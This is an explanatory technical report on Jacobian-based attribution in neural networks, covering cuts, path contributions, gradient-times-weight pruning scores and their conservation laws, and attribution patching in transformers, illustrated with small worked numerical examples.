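# Measuring how much a neural network's output depends on the connections between its layers: Jacobian-based attribution

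## Networks, cuts and derivatives

Jacobian-based attribution is a family of methods for estimating how much a neural network's output depends on the connections inside it. The direct way to measure this is to remove a connection, run the network again and see how the output changes. That takes one run per connection, and a large network has billions of them. Derivatives give an estimate for all the connections at once. Researchers use these estimates to choose which weights to delete when they prune a network to save memory and computation. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks produce their outputs, use them to search for the parts of a language model that matter to a particular behaviour. The estimates can be inaccurate because a derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a connection is usually a larger one.

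### Networks as graphs

A neural network is a long calculation made of simple steps, and it can be drawn as a directed graph. Each node holds a number. Each connection (or edge) multiplies the number at one node by a fixed weight and passes the product to another node. The receiving node adds up what arrives and applies a simple function to the sum. Following the connections never leads back to the same node. A common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks also add a constant, the bias, at each node. *Rank and computation of the pathlifting Jacobian of a DAG ReLU network* (Verbockhaven, 2026) treats each bias as an extra input whose value is always 1, so the same description covers networks with biases.

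The following network has no biases and is small enough to check by hand. It has one input x, two units in a first layer, two in a second, and one output y:

- x = 2
- a1 = ReLU(1·x) = 2 and a2 = ReLU(0.5·x) = 1
- b1 = ReLU(a1 + a2) = 3 and b2 = ReLU(2·a1 − a2) = 3
- y = b1 − 0.5·b2 = 1.5

There are eight connections and four routes from x to y. All four ReLU units receive positive sums, so all of them are on.

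### Cuts

A cut is a set of connections or intermediate values through which all influence from the input to the output must pass, with no member of the set downstream of another. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of how language models detect artificial changes to their own internal values, uses these two conditions to define a "complete cut". In the small network, the pair a1 and a2 is a cut, and so are the four connections between the first layer and the second. A cut can also have members at different depths, such as a1 and the connection from x to a2. The unit a1 alone is not a cut, because influence can also pass through a2. The set a1, b1, b2 is not a cut either, because b1 and b2 are downstream of a1.

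Without the second condition, a sum over a cut can count the same route more than once. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves that a certain gradient-based score adds up to the same total at every cut (conservation). The paper's stated requirement is that the set separates input from output and that every element is necessary for the separation. The connections x→a1, a2→b2 and b1→y meet this requirement, because dropping any one of them leaves a route from x to y that avoids the other two. Yet the route through a1 and b1 crosses the set twice, so a total over the set would count it twice. The theorem needs the stricter second condition, under which every route crosses the set exactly once.

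Given a cut, we want to know how much the output depends on each connection that crosses it, and on all of those connections together.

In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, the graph has a different shape because connections can skip layers. The model splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token position. Attention heads, which move information between positions, and MLPs, small networks that work on one position at a time, take this vector as input and add their outputs to it. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Each component receives the sum of everything that earlier layers have added, so it has a connection from every component in those layers. A cut halfway up the model therefore contains every connection from a component in the lower half to one in the upper half.

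The residual stream gives a more compact cut. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes it as the sole information bottleneck between layers, so its values at all token positions after any one layer form a cut. A single position is not enough, because attention in a later layer can bring in information from other positions.

### The Jacobian and its paths

Suppose a function takes P numbers and returns M numbers. Its Jacobian J at a given point is the matrix with M rows and P columns whose entry in row j and column i is the derivative of output j with respect to input i. If the inputs change by a small vector v, the outputs change by approximately J·v, and the error shrinks faster than v does. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) gives both the definition and this approximation. When the function has a single output, the Jacobian is the gradient written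 as a row.

A layered network applies one function to the result of another, and the chain rule says that the Jacobian of the whole is the product of the Jacobians of the layers, with the last layer on the left. Each factor depends on the values that its layer receives, so the product belongs to one particular input and may differ for the next. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the weight matrix with a row of zeros in place of each unit that is off. Since every unit in the example is on, its Jacobians are simply the weights:

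- from x to the a-layer, J₁ is the column (1, 0.5)
- from the a-layer to the b-layer, J₂ has the rows (1, 1) and (2, −1)
- from the b-layer to y, J₃ is the row (1, −0.5)

Their product J₃·J₂·J₁ is 0.75. If x rises by 0.01, y rises by 0.0075.

Multiplying the matrices out without collecting terms gives one term for each choice of a first-layer unit i and a second-layer unit j:

dy/dx = Σᵢ Σⱼ (dy/dbⱼ)·(dbⱼ/daᵢ)·(daᵢ/dx)

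Every term corresponds to a route from x to y and equals the product of the derivatives along that route. This result holds for any graph without loops, layered or not. In *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023), Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues trace it to a 1974 paper by Bauer.

A path contribution is the part of the output that one route carries: the starting value multiplied by the local derivatives along the route. With x = 2 as the starting value, the four contributions are:

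| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| x → a1 → b1 → y | 2 · 1 · 1 · 1 | +2 |
| x → a1 → b2 → y | 2 · 1 · 2 · (−0.5) | −2 |
| x → a2 → b1 → y | 2 · 0.5 · 1 · 1 | +1 |
| x → a2 → b2 → y | 2 · 0.5 · (−1) · (−0.5) | +0.5 |

They add up to the output, 1.5, because a ReLU network without biases is a purely linear function of its input as long as the same units stay on. The derivative times the input therefore equals the output (0.75 · 2 = 1.5). *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general form, in which the output is a sum over paths. Each path contributes the product of its weights, multiplied by a term that records the input value and whether the units on the path are on. With biases, the sum also includes the paths that start at the constant inputs.

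Real transformers contain operations that are not piecewise linear, such as the softmax function inside attention. Path contributions still exist there, but they may not add up to the output, and a unit whose response has flattened out can have a derivative near zero even though the output relies on it (saturation). Contributions can also cancel, as in the table, where the two routes through a1 carry +2 and −2 and sum to zero (cancellation). Cancellation is built into the gradient of a ReLU network, which *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proves is the difference between two non-negative quantities, one for each sign of path.

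### What one pass delivers and what it costs

A large network has too many paths to list. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each has a billion paths from any one input to any one output, and each further layer multiplies that number. Du and colleagues cite earlier work that scored about 40,000 paths one by one in a two-layer LSTM, an older type of language network. Applying the same approach to BERT, a transformer, required an approximation that might miss the right paths.

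Backpropagation computes the sum over all paths without tracing each one. It works backward from the output and, at each node, adds up what comes from the nodes above before going further down, so it handles each connection once. In the example, it starts with 1 at y and passes (1, −0.5) to the b-layer. The value at a1 is 1·1 + (−0.5)·2 = 0, and at a2 it is 1·1 + (−0.5)·(−1) = 1.5. The value at x is 0·1 + 1.5·0.5 = 0.75. This backward pass gives the derivative of y with respect to every intermediate value, and the derivative with respect to each weight takes only one more multiplication. It doesn't keep the contributions of individual paths, so the zero at a1 doesn't show that two nonzero contributions cancel there.

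A backward sweep computes a vector-Jacobian product: given a row vector u over the outputs, it returns u·J without building J. The forward counterpart, the Jacobian-vector product, starts from a direction v in the inputs and returns J·v. In the example, pushing a unit change of x forward gives (1, 0.5) at the a-layer, (1.5, 1.5) at the b-layer and 0.75 at y. The forward sweep thus shows how every internal value responds to one change at the input, while the backward sweep shows how one output responds to a change at any internal value.

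*Gradients without Backpropagation* (Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2022) explains that a full Jacobian needs one forward-mode run per input (column) or one backward run per output (row). For attribution, the output is usually a single number, such as the difference between a language model's scores for two candidate answers, so one backward pass gives its derivatives with respect to every connection in the network. The derivatives of one internal layer with respect to another take more computation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* puts this at one pass per source or target node and limits the calculation to nodes that had already scored high.

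Published estimates of the time and memory needed for a single pass differ. Baydin and colleagues give typical running times of 1 to 3 times the plain calculation for forward mode and 5 to 10 times for reverse mode, but warn that the figures depend heavily on the program. *Second-Order Forward-Mode Automatic Differentiation for Optimization* (2024) puts forward mode at about twice the plain calculation in both time and memory. The introspection study budgets four forward-pass units for one sweep of each kind, which assumes that a backward sweep takes no more computation than a forward one. That assumption is optimistic given the range of 5 to 10 for reverse mode. Reverse mode also has to store intermediate values from the forward run for the backward sweep, and in a large model memory can be a tighter limit than time. Still, a backward pass takes only a small multiple of the time of one run,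 however many connections it scores, while removing connections one at a time takes a separate run for each.

### Ablation and activation patching

Du and colleagues describe the gradient counterfactually, as giving the best guess at how the output would change if one moved the input a small distance in some direction. Interpretability researchers mostly care about larger changes, which they make in two standard ways.

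Ablation removes a component or connection, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measures the change in the output. Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find where the model processes the landmark, a researcher runs it on "The Louvre is in", saves the internal values, and copies some of them into the run about the Colosseum. If the output shifts from Rome towards Paris, those values carry information about the landmark. Setting them to zero would be a less specific test, because it would also disturb any other information they carry, such as that the sentence is in English.

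The terms "ablation" and "patching" are not used consistently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) counts patching as a kind of ablation, while Heimersheim and Nanda say that ablation to zero or to the mean can be seen as a kind of patching. This report keeps the two meanings separate. With both methods, the result depends on the baseline, the reference value from which one measures the change.

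Both interventions also work on a single connection. Patching the connection from one component to another changes the value the second receives from the first, while all other recipients still get the original value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that patching a component is equivalent to patching all of its outgoing connections at once.

In the example, the derivative correctly predicts the effect of removing one connection but overestimates the effect of removing another. Removing the connection from a2 to b1 lowers b1 from 3 to 2 and y from 1.5 to 0.5, which matches the path contribution of +1. The connection from a1 to b2 has a contribution of −2, so removing it, with the first connection restored, should raise y to 3.5. But y rises only to 3, because the sum arriving at b2 falls to −1 and the ReLU sets it to zero, whereas the prediction is correct only if b2 stays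 active.

Different interventions can also give different results. Ablating a1 by setting it to zero lowers y from 1.5 to 1, a third of the output, so a1 looks fairly important. When a1 is instead patched into the run on x = 2 with its value from the run on x = 1, which is 1, b1 is 2, b2 is 1 and y is still 1.5, so a1 looks irrelevant. The derivative of zero matches the patching result because patching changes a1 by less than ablation does, and b2 stays on throughout that change.

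*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) argues that, in a simplified model, the effects of patching and ablation depend on different quantities, and neither effect bounds the other without further assumptions. It attributes this to redundancy. If several components each carry enough signal to flip a later unit, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one may change nothing because the others remain.

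The direction of patching also matters. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C that responds only if A and B are both intact. Copying A's clean value into a corrupted run does nothing, because B is still corrupted, but copying A's corrupted value into a clean run breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough for C, the pattern reverses. A derivative score may therefore closely match the result of one of these experiments but not the other on the same network, so anyone who claims the score is accurate has to specify which experiment it predicts.

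## Multiplying each weight by its gradient

Ranking connections by the size of the output's derivative with respect to each weight puts the weights in a chain in reverse order of size, so the smallest looks the most important. This is the simplest ranking to compute, because a backward pass gives the derivative for every weight. Suppose the input is 1 and the signal passes through three weights in a row, 2, 0.5 and 3, so that y = w1·w2·w3 = 3. The derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other two: 1.5 for w1, 6 for w2 and 1 for w3.

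In such a chain of any length, the derivative of the output y with respect to a weight w is y/w, which is inversely proportional to the weight. This is the basis of a general objection to derivative-based attribution, which assumes that a weight's contribution should be proportional to its size. Under that assumption, derivatives rank the weights in exactly the wrong order, so they are a poor tool for finding the parts of a network that contribute most to its output.

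Multiplying each derivative by its weight removes the inversion: 1.5·2, 6·0.5 and 1·3 are all 3. The product is the gradient-times-weight score, or synaptic saliency in the pruning literature:

S(w) = w · ∂R/∂w

R is whatever single number one wants to attribute, such as the output or the training loss (the error that training reduces).

The score still doesn't answer the objection, because every weight in a chain gets an equal share regardless of its size. Equal shares are defensible, though. Setting any one of the three weights to zero takes the output from 3 to 0, so ablation also gives them equal scores. The size of a weight in a ReLU network is also partly arbitrary, because you can double a unit's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output for any input. A score proportional to weight size would change under this rescaling, as would the raw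 derivative, but the weight multiplied by its derivative would not.

The three scores add up to 9, three times the output, because each connection carries the whole output. Adding scores therefore makes sense only within a cut.

### Gates on connections

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) derives the same product by considering the effect of removing a connection. It multiplies each weight w by a gate c, so the connection is intact at c = 1 and absent at c = 0. Instead of measuring the change in the loss L between those two values for each connection, it uses the derivative of L with respect to c at c = 1. Since L depends on c and w only through c·w, this derivative equals w·∂L/∂w.

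The raw derivative misleads because it measures the effect of adding the same small amount to each weight, and adding 0.01 changes a weight of 0.5 by 2% but a weight of 3 by only a third of a percent. The gate derivative measures the effect of shrinking each weight by the same percentage.

The score of a single connection is the product of the value at its source, its weight, and the derivative of R with respect to the sum arriving at its target. In the small network from the previous section, with R = y, the connection from x to a2 scores 2·0.5·1.5 = 1.5. This equals the sum of the contributions of the paths that run through the connection, +1 and +0.5.

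### Why every cut has the same total

Tanaka and colleagues prove two conservation theorems for these scores. Under the theorem for single units, the scores of a hidden unit's incoming connections, including its bias, have the same sum as the scores of its outgoing connections.

To see why, let z be the sum arriving at the unit, φ(z) the unit's output, and g the derivative of R with respect to φ(z).

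- An outgoing connection with weight w, leading to a unit whose incoming sum is z′, scores w·φ(z)·∂R/∂z′. The terms w·∂R/∂z′ add up to g, so the outgoing scores add up to φ(z)·g.
- An incoming connection with weight w that brings in the value h scores w·h·∂R/∂z. The terms w·h add up to z, so the incoming scores add up to z·∂R/∂z, which the chain rule turns into z·φ′(z)·g.

The two totals agree if φ(z) = z·φ′(z). ReLU meets this condition because φ(z) = z and the slope is 1 when the unit is on, and both φ(z) and the slope are 0 when it is off. Linear units and leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of zeroing them, meet it too.

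The theorem for whole networks extends this to any cut. The scores in a cut add up to the sum of y·∂R/∂y over the outputs, which also equals the sum of x·∂R/∂x over the inputs. The proof moves the cut through the network one unit at a time. Because the graph has no loops, at least one unit on the output side has incoming connections only from the input side. Moving that unit across replaces its incoming connections in the cut with its outgoing ones, and by the single-unit theorem the total stays the same. Repeating this step leaves only the connections into the outputs, and the scores of those entering each output y add up to y·∂R/∂y. Moving the cut in the other direction gives the sum over the inputs.

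The small network confirms the result:

| Cut | Scores | Total | Average per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| x to the a-layer | 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| a-layer to b-layer | 2, −2, 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.375 |
| b-layer to y | 3, −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A cut can also include connections at different depths. The connection from x to a2 and the two connections leaving a1 score 1.5, 2 and −2, which again add up to 1.5. By contrast, the scores of the set x→a1, a2→b2 and b1→y from the previous section add up to 3.5. The extra 2 is the contribution of the route that crosses the set twice.

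Biases need a correction because they add signal partway through the network. Adding a bias of 1 to b1 raises b1 to 4 and y to 2.5. The weights in the last cut now score 4 and −1.5, a total of 2.5, but those in each of the two earlier cuts still total 1.5, and the difference of 1 is the bias's score. In a layered network, the conserved total at a layer is the sum of its weight scores plus the scores of all biases from that layer onwards.

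Conservation fails for many other activation functions. Tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, has a value of 0.96 at z = 2, while z·φ′(z) is only 0.14, so the scores entering the unit add up to about 15% of those leaving it. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, the entering scores add up to more than the leaving ones at z = 1, where its value is 0.84 and z·φ′(z) is 1.08. Gated MLPs, common in recent language models, multiply two signals computed from the same input, and the multiplication alone doubles the total on the input side. Tanaka and colleagues show that their laws cover convolutional, pooling and residual layers as well as fully connected ones, but a transformer with components such as GELU or gated MLPs doesn't have the same total at every cut.

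Normalisation breaks the law more drastically. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's incoming sum to a standard spread across a batch of examples, so multiplying all the unit's incoming weights by a positive constant doesn't change the unit's output. The derivative of R with respect to that constant is therefore zero. This derivative equals the sum of the incoming scores, so those scores total zero however important the unit is. Layer normalisation, the version used in transformers, rescales a whole vector at once, so the scores total zero across all the connections that feed the vector.

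### Large layers and layer collapse

If every layer has the same total, the total can't show which layer matters more. The average score in a layer is then that total divided by the layer's number of weights. The middle cut in the table has twice as many connections as the others and half their average. An algorithm that ranks all the weights in a network together and deletes the lowest will therefore delete the most weights from the largest layer, whatever that layer does.

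Tanaka and colleagues tested this on VGG networks, image classifiers made of stacked convolutional layers. They pruned the networks before training, when the weights were still random. In VGG-19, they compared four ways of scoring weights while increasing the compression ratio, the number of original weights per surviving weight, from 1 to a million:

- Random scores thin all layers at the same rate, so the smallest layer runs out first.
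- Weight magnitude empties the widest layers first, because the usual initialisation gives them smaller weights.
- SNIP, which uses the absolute value of the gradient-times-weight score, cuts most deeply into the layer with the most weights.
- GraSP, which replaces the gradient with a product of first and second derivatives, does the same.

Once a layer has no weights left, no signal can get through and the network can't learn. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer collapse. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, layer collapse makes accuracy drop suddenly at a compression ratio far below the theoretical limit of one remaining weight per layer.

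The theorem alone doesn't explain the result for SNIP, because absolute values are not conserved. In the small network, their totals are 1.5, 5.5 and 4.5. The evidence for SNIP is empirical. In VGG-19, a layer's average SNIP score was roughly inversely proportional to its size, even with batch normalisation.

Pruning in several rounds reduces the problem. When a large layer loses weights, its total score is spread over fewer connections, so their scores rise relative to those in other layers when the algorithm recomputes them. Recomputing SNIP scores after each round delayed the collapse of VGG-16 but didn't prevent it. Tanaka and colleagues prove that pruning never causes avoidable collapse if the scores are positive and conserved and each round removes less than one layer's total score. Deleting a whole cut in one round would remove at least that total. Their method, SynFlow, uses an objective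 that makes every score positive.

They also use conservation to explain why pruning by magnitude works with retraining between rounds. Under gradient descent with very small steps, half the square of a weight changes at a rate of −w·∂L/∂w, which is the weight's gradient-times-weight score with its sign reversed. In a fully connected network without biases, the sum of squared weights therefore changes at the same rate in every layer. This pushes the sums towards the same value during training, a pattern that appeared in a VGG-19 trained on CIFAR-10.

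These experiments provide little evidence about whether the scores pick out the right connections within a layer. Tanaka and colleagues discuss a follow-up study by Frankle and colleagues, who randomly shuffled the surviving connections within each layer and found that the pruned networks trained about as well as before. Performance depended on how many connections each layer kept. Tanaka and colleagues accept this finding for convolutional networks at low compression, but reply that SynFlow was designed to get the proportions between layers right. They also report that removing the connections with the highest SynFlow scores first ruins accuracy immediately, whereas reversing the SNIP ranking causes only a moderate loss and reversing the GraSP ranking has no noticeable effect. A high SNIP score before training is therefore weak evidence that a particular connection matters.

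### Earlier scores for units and weights

Mozer and Smolensky used gates long before SNIP, in *Skeletonization* (1989). They put a gate α on each unit of a trained network and measured the unit's relevance as −∂E/∂α, where E is the error. This equals minus the sum of w·∂E/∂w over the unit's outgoing connections. A positive value predicts that removing the unit will raise the error. They noticed that a unit with large outgoing weights can be unimportant, because its effects may cancel or may reach units near saturation. They also suggested using the same gates on single connections.

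One of their experiments shows how much the relevance scores depend on the choice of R. They trained a network with four binary inputs, A to D, to turn its output on if A and B were both on, or if all four inputs were off. One hidden unit learned the rule about A and B, which accounts for 15 of the 16 cases, and another learned the exception. When relevance was computed from the absolute error, the rule unit averaged 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With the squared error, the rule unit averaged 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033. The order reversed because the derivative of a squared error approaches zero as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the 15 ordinary cases more exactly than the exception.

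Optimal Brain Damage, a method by LeCun, Denker and Solla from the same period, uses second derivatives because of the same difficulty. Its score is ½·w²·∂²L/∂w². Suppose the loss is (w − 1)² and training has brought its single weight to 1. The gradient is 0, so the gradient-times-weight score is 0, yet deleting the weight raises the loss from 0 to 1. The second derivative is 2, so the Optimal Brain Damage score is 1, which equals the actual increase. The method keeps only the diagonal of the matrix of second derivatives, because large networks have too many pairs of weights for the full matrix to be practical.

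SNIP returned to first derivatives and avoided the problem by scoring networks before training. Its score for each weight is |w·∂L/∂w| divided by the sum of this quantity over all weights. Lee and colleagues dropped the sign because they reasoned that a connection with a strong effect on the loss in either direction is worth keeping for training to adjust. They computed the score from a single batch of about 100 images. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later used the formula for interpretability, to extract the connections behind particular features in vision networks.

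*Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019) defines the importance of a weight in a trained network as the squared change in the loss when that weight is removed. A first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes the loss keeps its current slope as the weight moves to zero, turns this into (w·∂L/∂w)². On one batch of data, this score ranks single weights exactly as SNIP does, since squaring doesn't change the order of absolute values.

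One can score a group of weights, such as all those belonging to one unit, by adding the signed scores and squaring the sum, or by squaring each score and then adding. The two connections leaving a1 in the small network score 2 and −2, so the group scores 0 by the first method and 8 by the second. Molchanov and colleagues found that the squared sum correlated very poorly with the true effect of removing large groups, because the expected gradients approach zero at the end of training. Both options remain in use. *Damage-Aware Bandit Pruning for Vision and Language Transformers* (2026) compares its own method with the absolute value of the signed sum and with the sum of squares.

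### Trained language models

At the end of training, a language model's average loss gradient is close to zero, so the first-order score has the same weakness as in the one-weight example. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) sets the first-order term to zero in its derivation and keeps the second-order term, but notes that people often use the first-order score anyway. *MoreauPruner* (2024) explains that they do so because second derivatives are impractical to compute for models this large. It adds that the simple gradient is sensitive to small changes in the weights, which makes the choice of weights to prune unstable.

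A weight's gradient can average to zero without being zero on each piece of text. If it is +1 on one batch and −1 on another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives an average of 1. Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, measured the difference on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on a collection of Wikipedia text. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.47.

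| Weights removed | Weight size × mean absolute gradient | Weight size alone | Weight size × absolute mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.66 | 6.71 | 9.31 |
| 70% | 10.99 | 12.06 | 17.55 |
| 90% | 20.98 | 32.64 | 33.22 |

Gradients help a great deal at 90% if one takes absolute values before averaging, but are worse than no gradients if one averages first. These results come from single runs, and the method prunes in 32 rounds with some retraining after each, so the figures reflect the whole procedure rather than the score alone. But *F-WANDA* (2026) reports a similar effect with squares. It uses the mean squared gradient to decide how much to prune from each layer. With half its weights removed this way, LLaMA-2-7B scores 43.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, against 41.5% for a method without gradients. Squaring the mean gradient instead makes the layers' shares almost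 uniform, and its MMLU score falls to 41.6%.

The gradient-free method in that comparison is Wanda, which scores a weight by its absolute value times the norm of its input, the overall size of the values it receives across a sample of text. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) explains that the input is included because some small weights in language models carry very large values. Wanda keeps two of the three factors in the gradient-times-weight score and leaves out the derivative through the later layers. It measures how strong a signal the connection delivers but not whether later layers use it. In the small network, Wanda would give the connection from a1 to b2 a score of 4 and the one from a1 to b1 a score of 2, although their gradient-times-weight scores are equal in size.

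Wanda is popular largely because it takes less computation and memory than gradient-based scores. *StructPrune* (2025) chooses it because SNIP-type and second-derivative scores often require too much computation or are numerically unstable in large models, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) identifies computing and storing gradients as the main remaining overhead of first-order methods. *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) concludes from earlier work that the quality of a pruned language model depends not only on the choice of score but also on the text sample used to compute the scores and on how the pruning is divided among layers. The conservation theorems show that gradient-times-weight scores are a poor guide to that division.

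The score also works with a baseline other than zero. To find which weight changes during a round of training produced a new behaviour, one can multiply each weight's derivative by its change in value. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested a refinement that averages the derivative over points between the old and new versions of the model. Restoring the top-ranked 1 or 2% of weights to their old values largely reversed the behaviour but also damaged unrelated abilities. When they instead trained a mask to choose the weights, restoring the same share reversed the behaviour more fully and left most other abilities intact.

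## Scoring the signals that cross a cut

The gradient-times-weight score multiplies the signal a connection delivers by the derivative of R with respect to the sum arriving at its target. The weight enters only through the signal, so we can score the signal directly. This is the natural choice in a transformer, because the link between two components through the residual stream has no weight of its own. Scoring signals also makes it easy to use a baseline other than zero, such as the signal's value on another prompt.

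### Attribution patching

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. The model completes the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store ...", with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". R is the logit (the model's raw score for a possible next token) of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Activation patching takes a separate run for each activation. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from the slope of R. Let a be the activation's value in the run that receives the patch and a′ its value in the other run. The Taylor expansion of R around a is:

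R(a′) = R(a) + (a′ − a)·∂R/∂a + terms in higher powers of (a′ − a)

Dropping the higher powers leaves the attribution patching score:

change in R ≈ (a′ − a)·∂R/∂a

If the activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, one multiplies element by element and adds up the products.

In the small network from the first section, patching values from the run on x = 1 into the run on x = 2 lowers the unit a2 from 1 to 0.5. The derivative of y with respect to a2 is 1.5, so the estimated change in y is −0.75. Running the patch lowers y from 1.5 to 0.75, which matches the estimate exactly because no unit switches off during the change.

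The derivative must be taken in the run that receives the patch. Nanda patches clean values into the corrupted run, so he takes gradients on the corrupted prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, patch corrupted values into the clean run and take gradients on the clean prompt. The two sets of scores can differ by more than a sign because the slope of R may differ between the runs.

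The choice of R can also make every score zero. An earlier patching method, ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), measures damage with the KL divergence between the patched model's predictions and the intact model's. This divergence is zero before any patch and can't be negative, so it is at a minimum in the unpatched run and its gradient there is zero. The training loss causes the same problem in a fully trained network. Syed and colleagues avoid it by using task-specific quantities such as the logit difference. Nanda also advises against using the probability of the right answer, because it depends exponentially on the logits. A patch that recovers half the difference in log probability, which is a large effect, can look negligible on the probability scale.

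The contrast prompt also matters, because a component with the same value in both runs scores zero. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) cites several earlier studies in which a different contrast for the same task led to different important components. With only one prompt, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) uses zero as the baseline, so the scores include everything a contrast prompt would have removed.

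### From components to connections

A component's score covers its influence on everything that comes later. To score one connection, let o be the sender's output and v the receiver's input, which is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. Patching only this connection changes v by o′ − o. The first-order estimate of the effect is:

change in R ≈ (o′ − o)·∂R/∂v

Syed and colleagues call this edge attribution patching. They point out that connections don't need separate gradients. Since v is a plain sum, the derivative of R with respect to any one term equals the derivative with respect to v, so each receiver needs only one gradient for all its incoming connections. An ordinary backward pass computes the gradients for all receivers. To rank the connections, they take the absolute value of each score and average it over many prompt pairs.

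The gradient ∂R/∂v must include only what flows back through this receiver. Many components take their input from the same residual stream, so the gradient at the stream itself includes contributions from all of them. Nanda suggests picturing a copy of the stream that feeds only this receiver, while everything else uses the original. ∂R/∂v is the derivative of R with respect to that copy.

With a zero baseline (o′ = 0), the estimate becomes −o·∂R/∂v. This is the gradient-times-weight score of the previous section with its sign reversed, because it estimates the effect of removing the signal. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to compare language models of about 7 billion weights before and after further training on mathematics. A zero baseline needs no contrast prompt,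 so one forward and one backward pass are enough.

The names in the literature overlap. Nanda describes the calculation for connections as a form of path patching, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "edge attribution patching" for the scores of whole components.

Nanda computed a score for every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the prompts about John and Mary. Most scores were close to zero. The largest included some of the connections that researchers had already found by hand. For example, head 6 in layer 8 received strong signals from heads that detect repeated words, and it influenced the heads that copy a name to the output. Nanda calls the results somewhat messy and recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then testing them with real interventions.

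### Counting the passes

Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. Nanda counts the backward pass as two forward passes, for a total of four. Activation patching takes a separate forward pass for each attention head at each token position. GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, has 1,200 heads, so a prompt of 100 tokens requires 120,000 passes, and attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster.

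The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Each head has three inputs: the query and the key, which determine the positions it takes information from, and the value, which determines what it moves. If we count these inputs separately and include the initial token embedding and the final output, there are 32,491 connections. Patching them one at a time takes 32,491 forward passes per prompt pair, while edge attribution patching still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. It also needs a dot product for each sender-receiver pair, but a matrix multiplication can compute these together.

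*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) used attribution because it analysed many checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) and judged patching more accurate but too slow. A compromise is to estimate all the scores with attribution, then patch only the components or connections that score highest. This works if the errors are mostly false alarms, but Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identify two kinds of failure that cause attribution to miss important components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) finds that four components of GPT-2 account for 80% of the total error, so patching just those four would remove most of it.

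### A layer boundary as a cut

As in the first section, the cut between two layers of a transformer consists of every connection from a component below the boundary to one above it, with the embedding among the senders and the final output among the receivers. The components of a single layer don't form a cut, because the residual stream carries earlier signals past them.

The edge scores in such a cut sum to a simple expression. Let r be the residual stream at the boundary and Δr its change between the two runs.

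- For one receiver, the gradient ∂R/∂v is the same for all senders. The changes in the senders' outputs add up to Δr, so the scores of the connections into this receiver add up to Δr·∂R/∂v.
- The stream at the boundary affects R only by being part of the inputs of the receivers above. By the chain rule, the gradients at all these inputs add up to ∂R/∂r.

The scores of all connections that cross the boundary therefore add up to Δr·∂R/∂r, the attribution patching score of the whole residual stream. With many token positions, the total is the sum of this product over all positions.

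A toy model with a single number in its stream makes the calculation concrete. The stream starts at x. Component A adds 2x, which makes the stream 3x. Component B then adds the square of the stream, so the output is R = 3x + 9x². On x = 1 the output is 12, and on x = 0.9 it is 9.99. Patching values from the second run into the first gives these results for the four connections that cross the boundary between A and B:

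| Connection | Change in signal | Gradient at receiver | Estimate | Effect of a real patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x → B | −0.1 | 6 | −0.6 | −0.59 |
| A → B | −0.2 | 6 | −1.2 | −1.16 |
| x → output | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| A → output | −0.2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The estimates add up to −2.1, which equals the change in the stream (−0.3) times the gradient there (7). The real effects, measured one at a time, add up to −2.05, but patching all four connections together changes the output by −2.01. Even exact individual effects don't add up to the combined effect if the signals interact, as they do when B squares their sum. The estimates leave out these interactions, so they always add up to the estimate for the whole stream.

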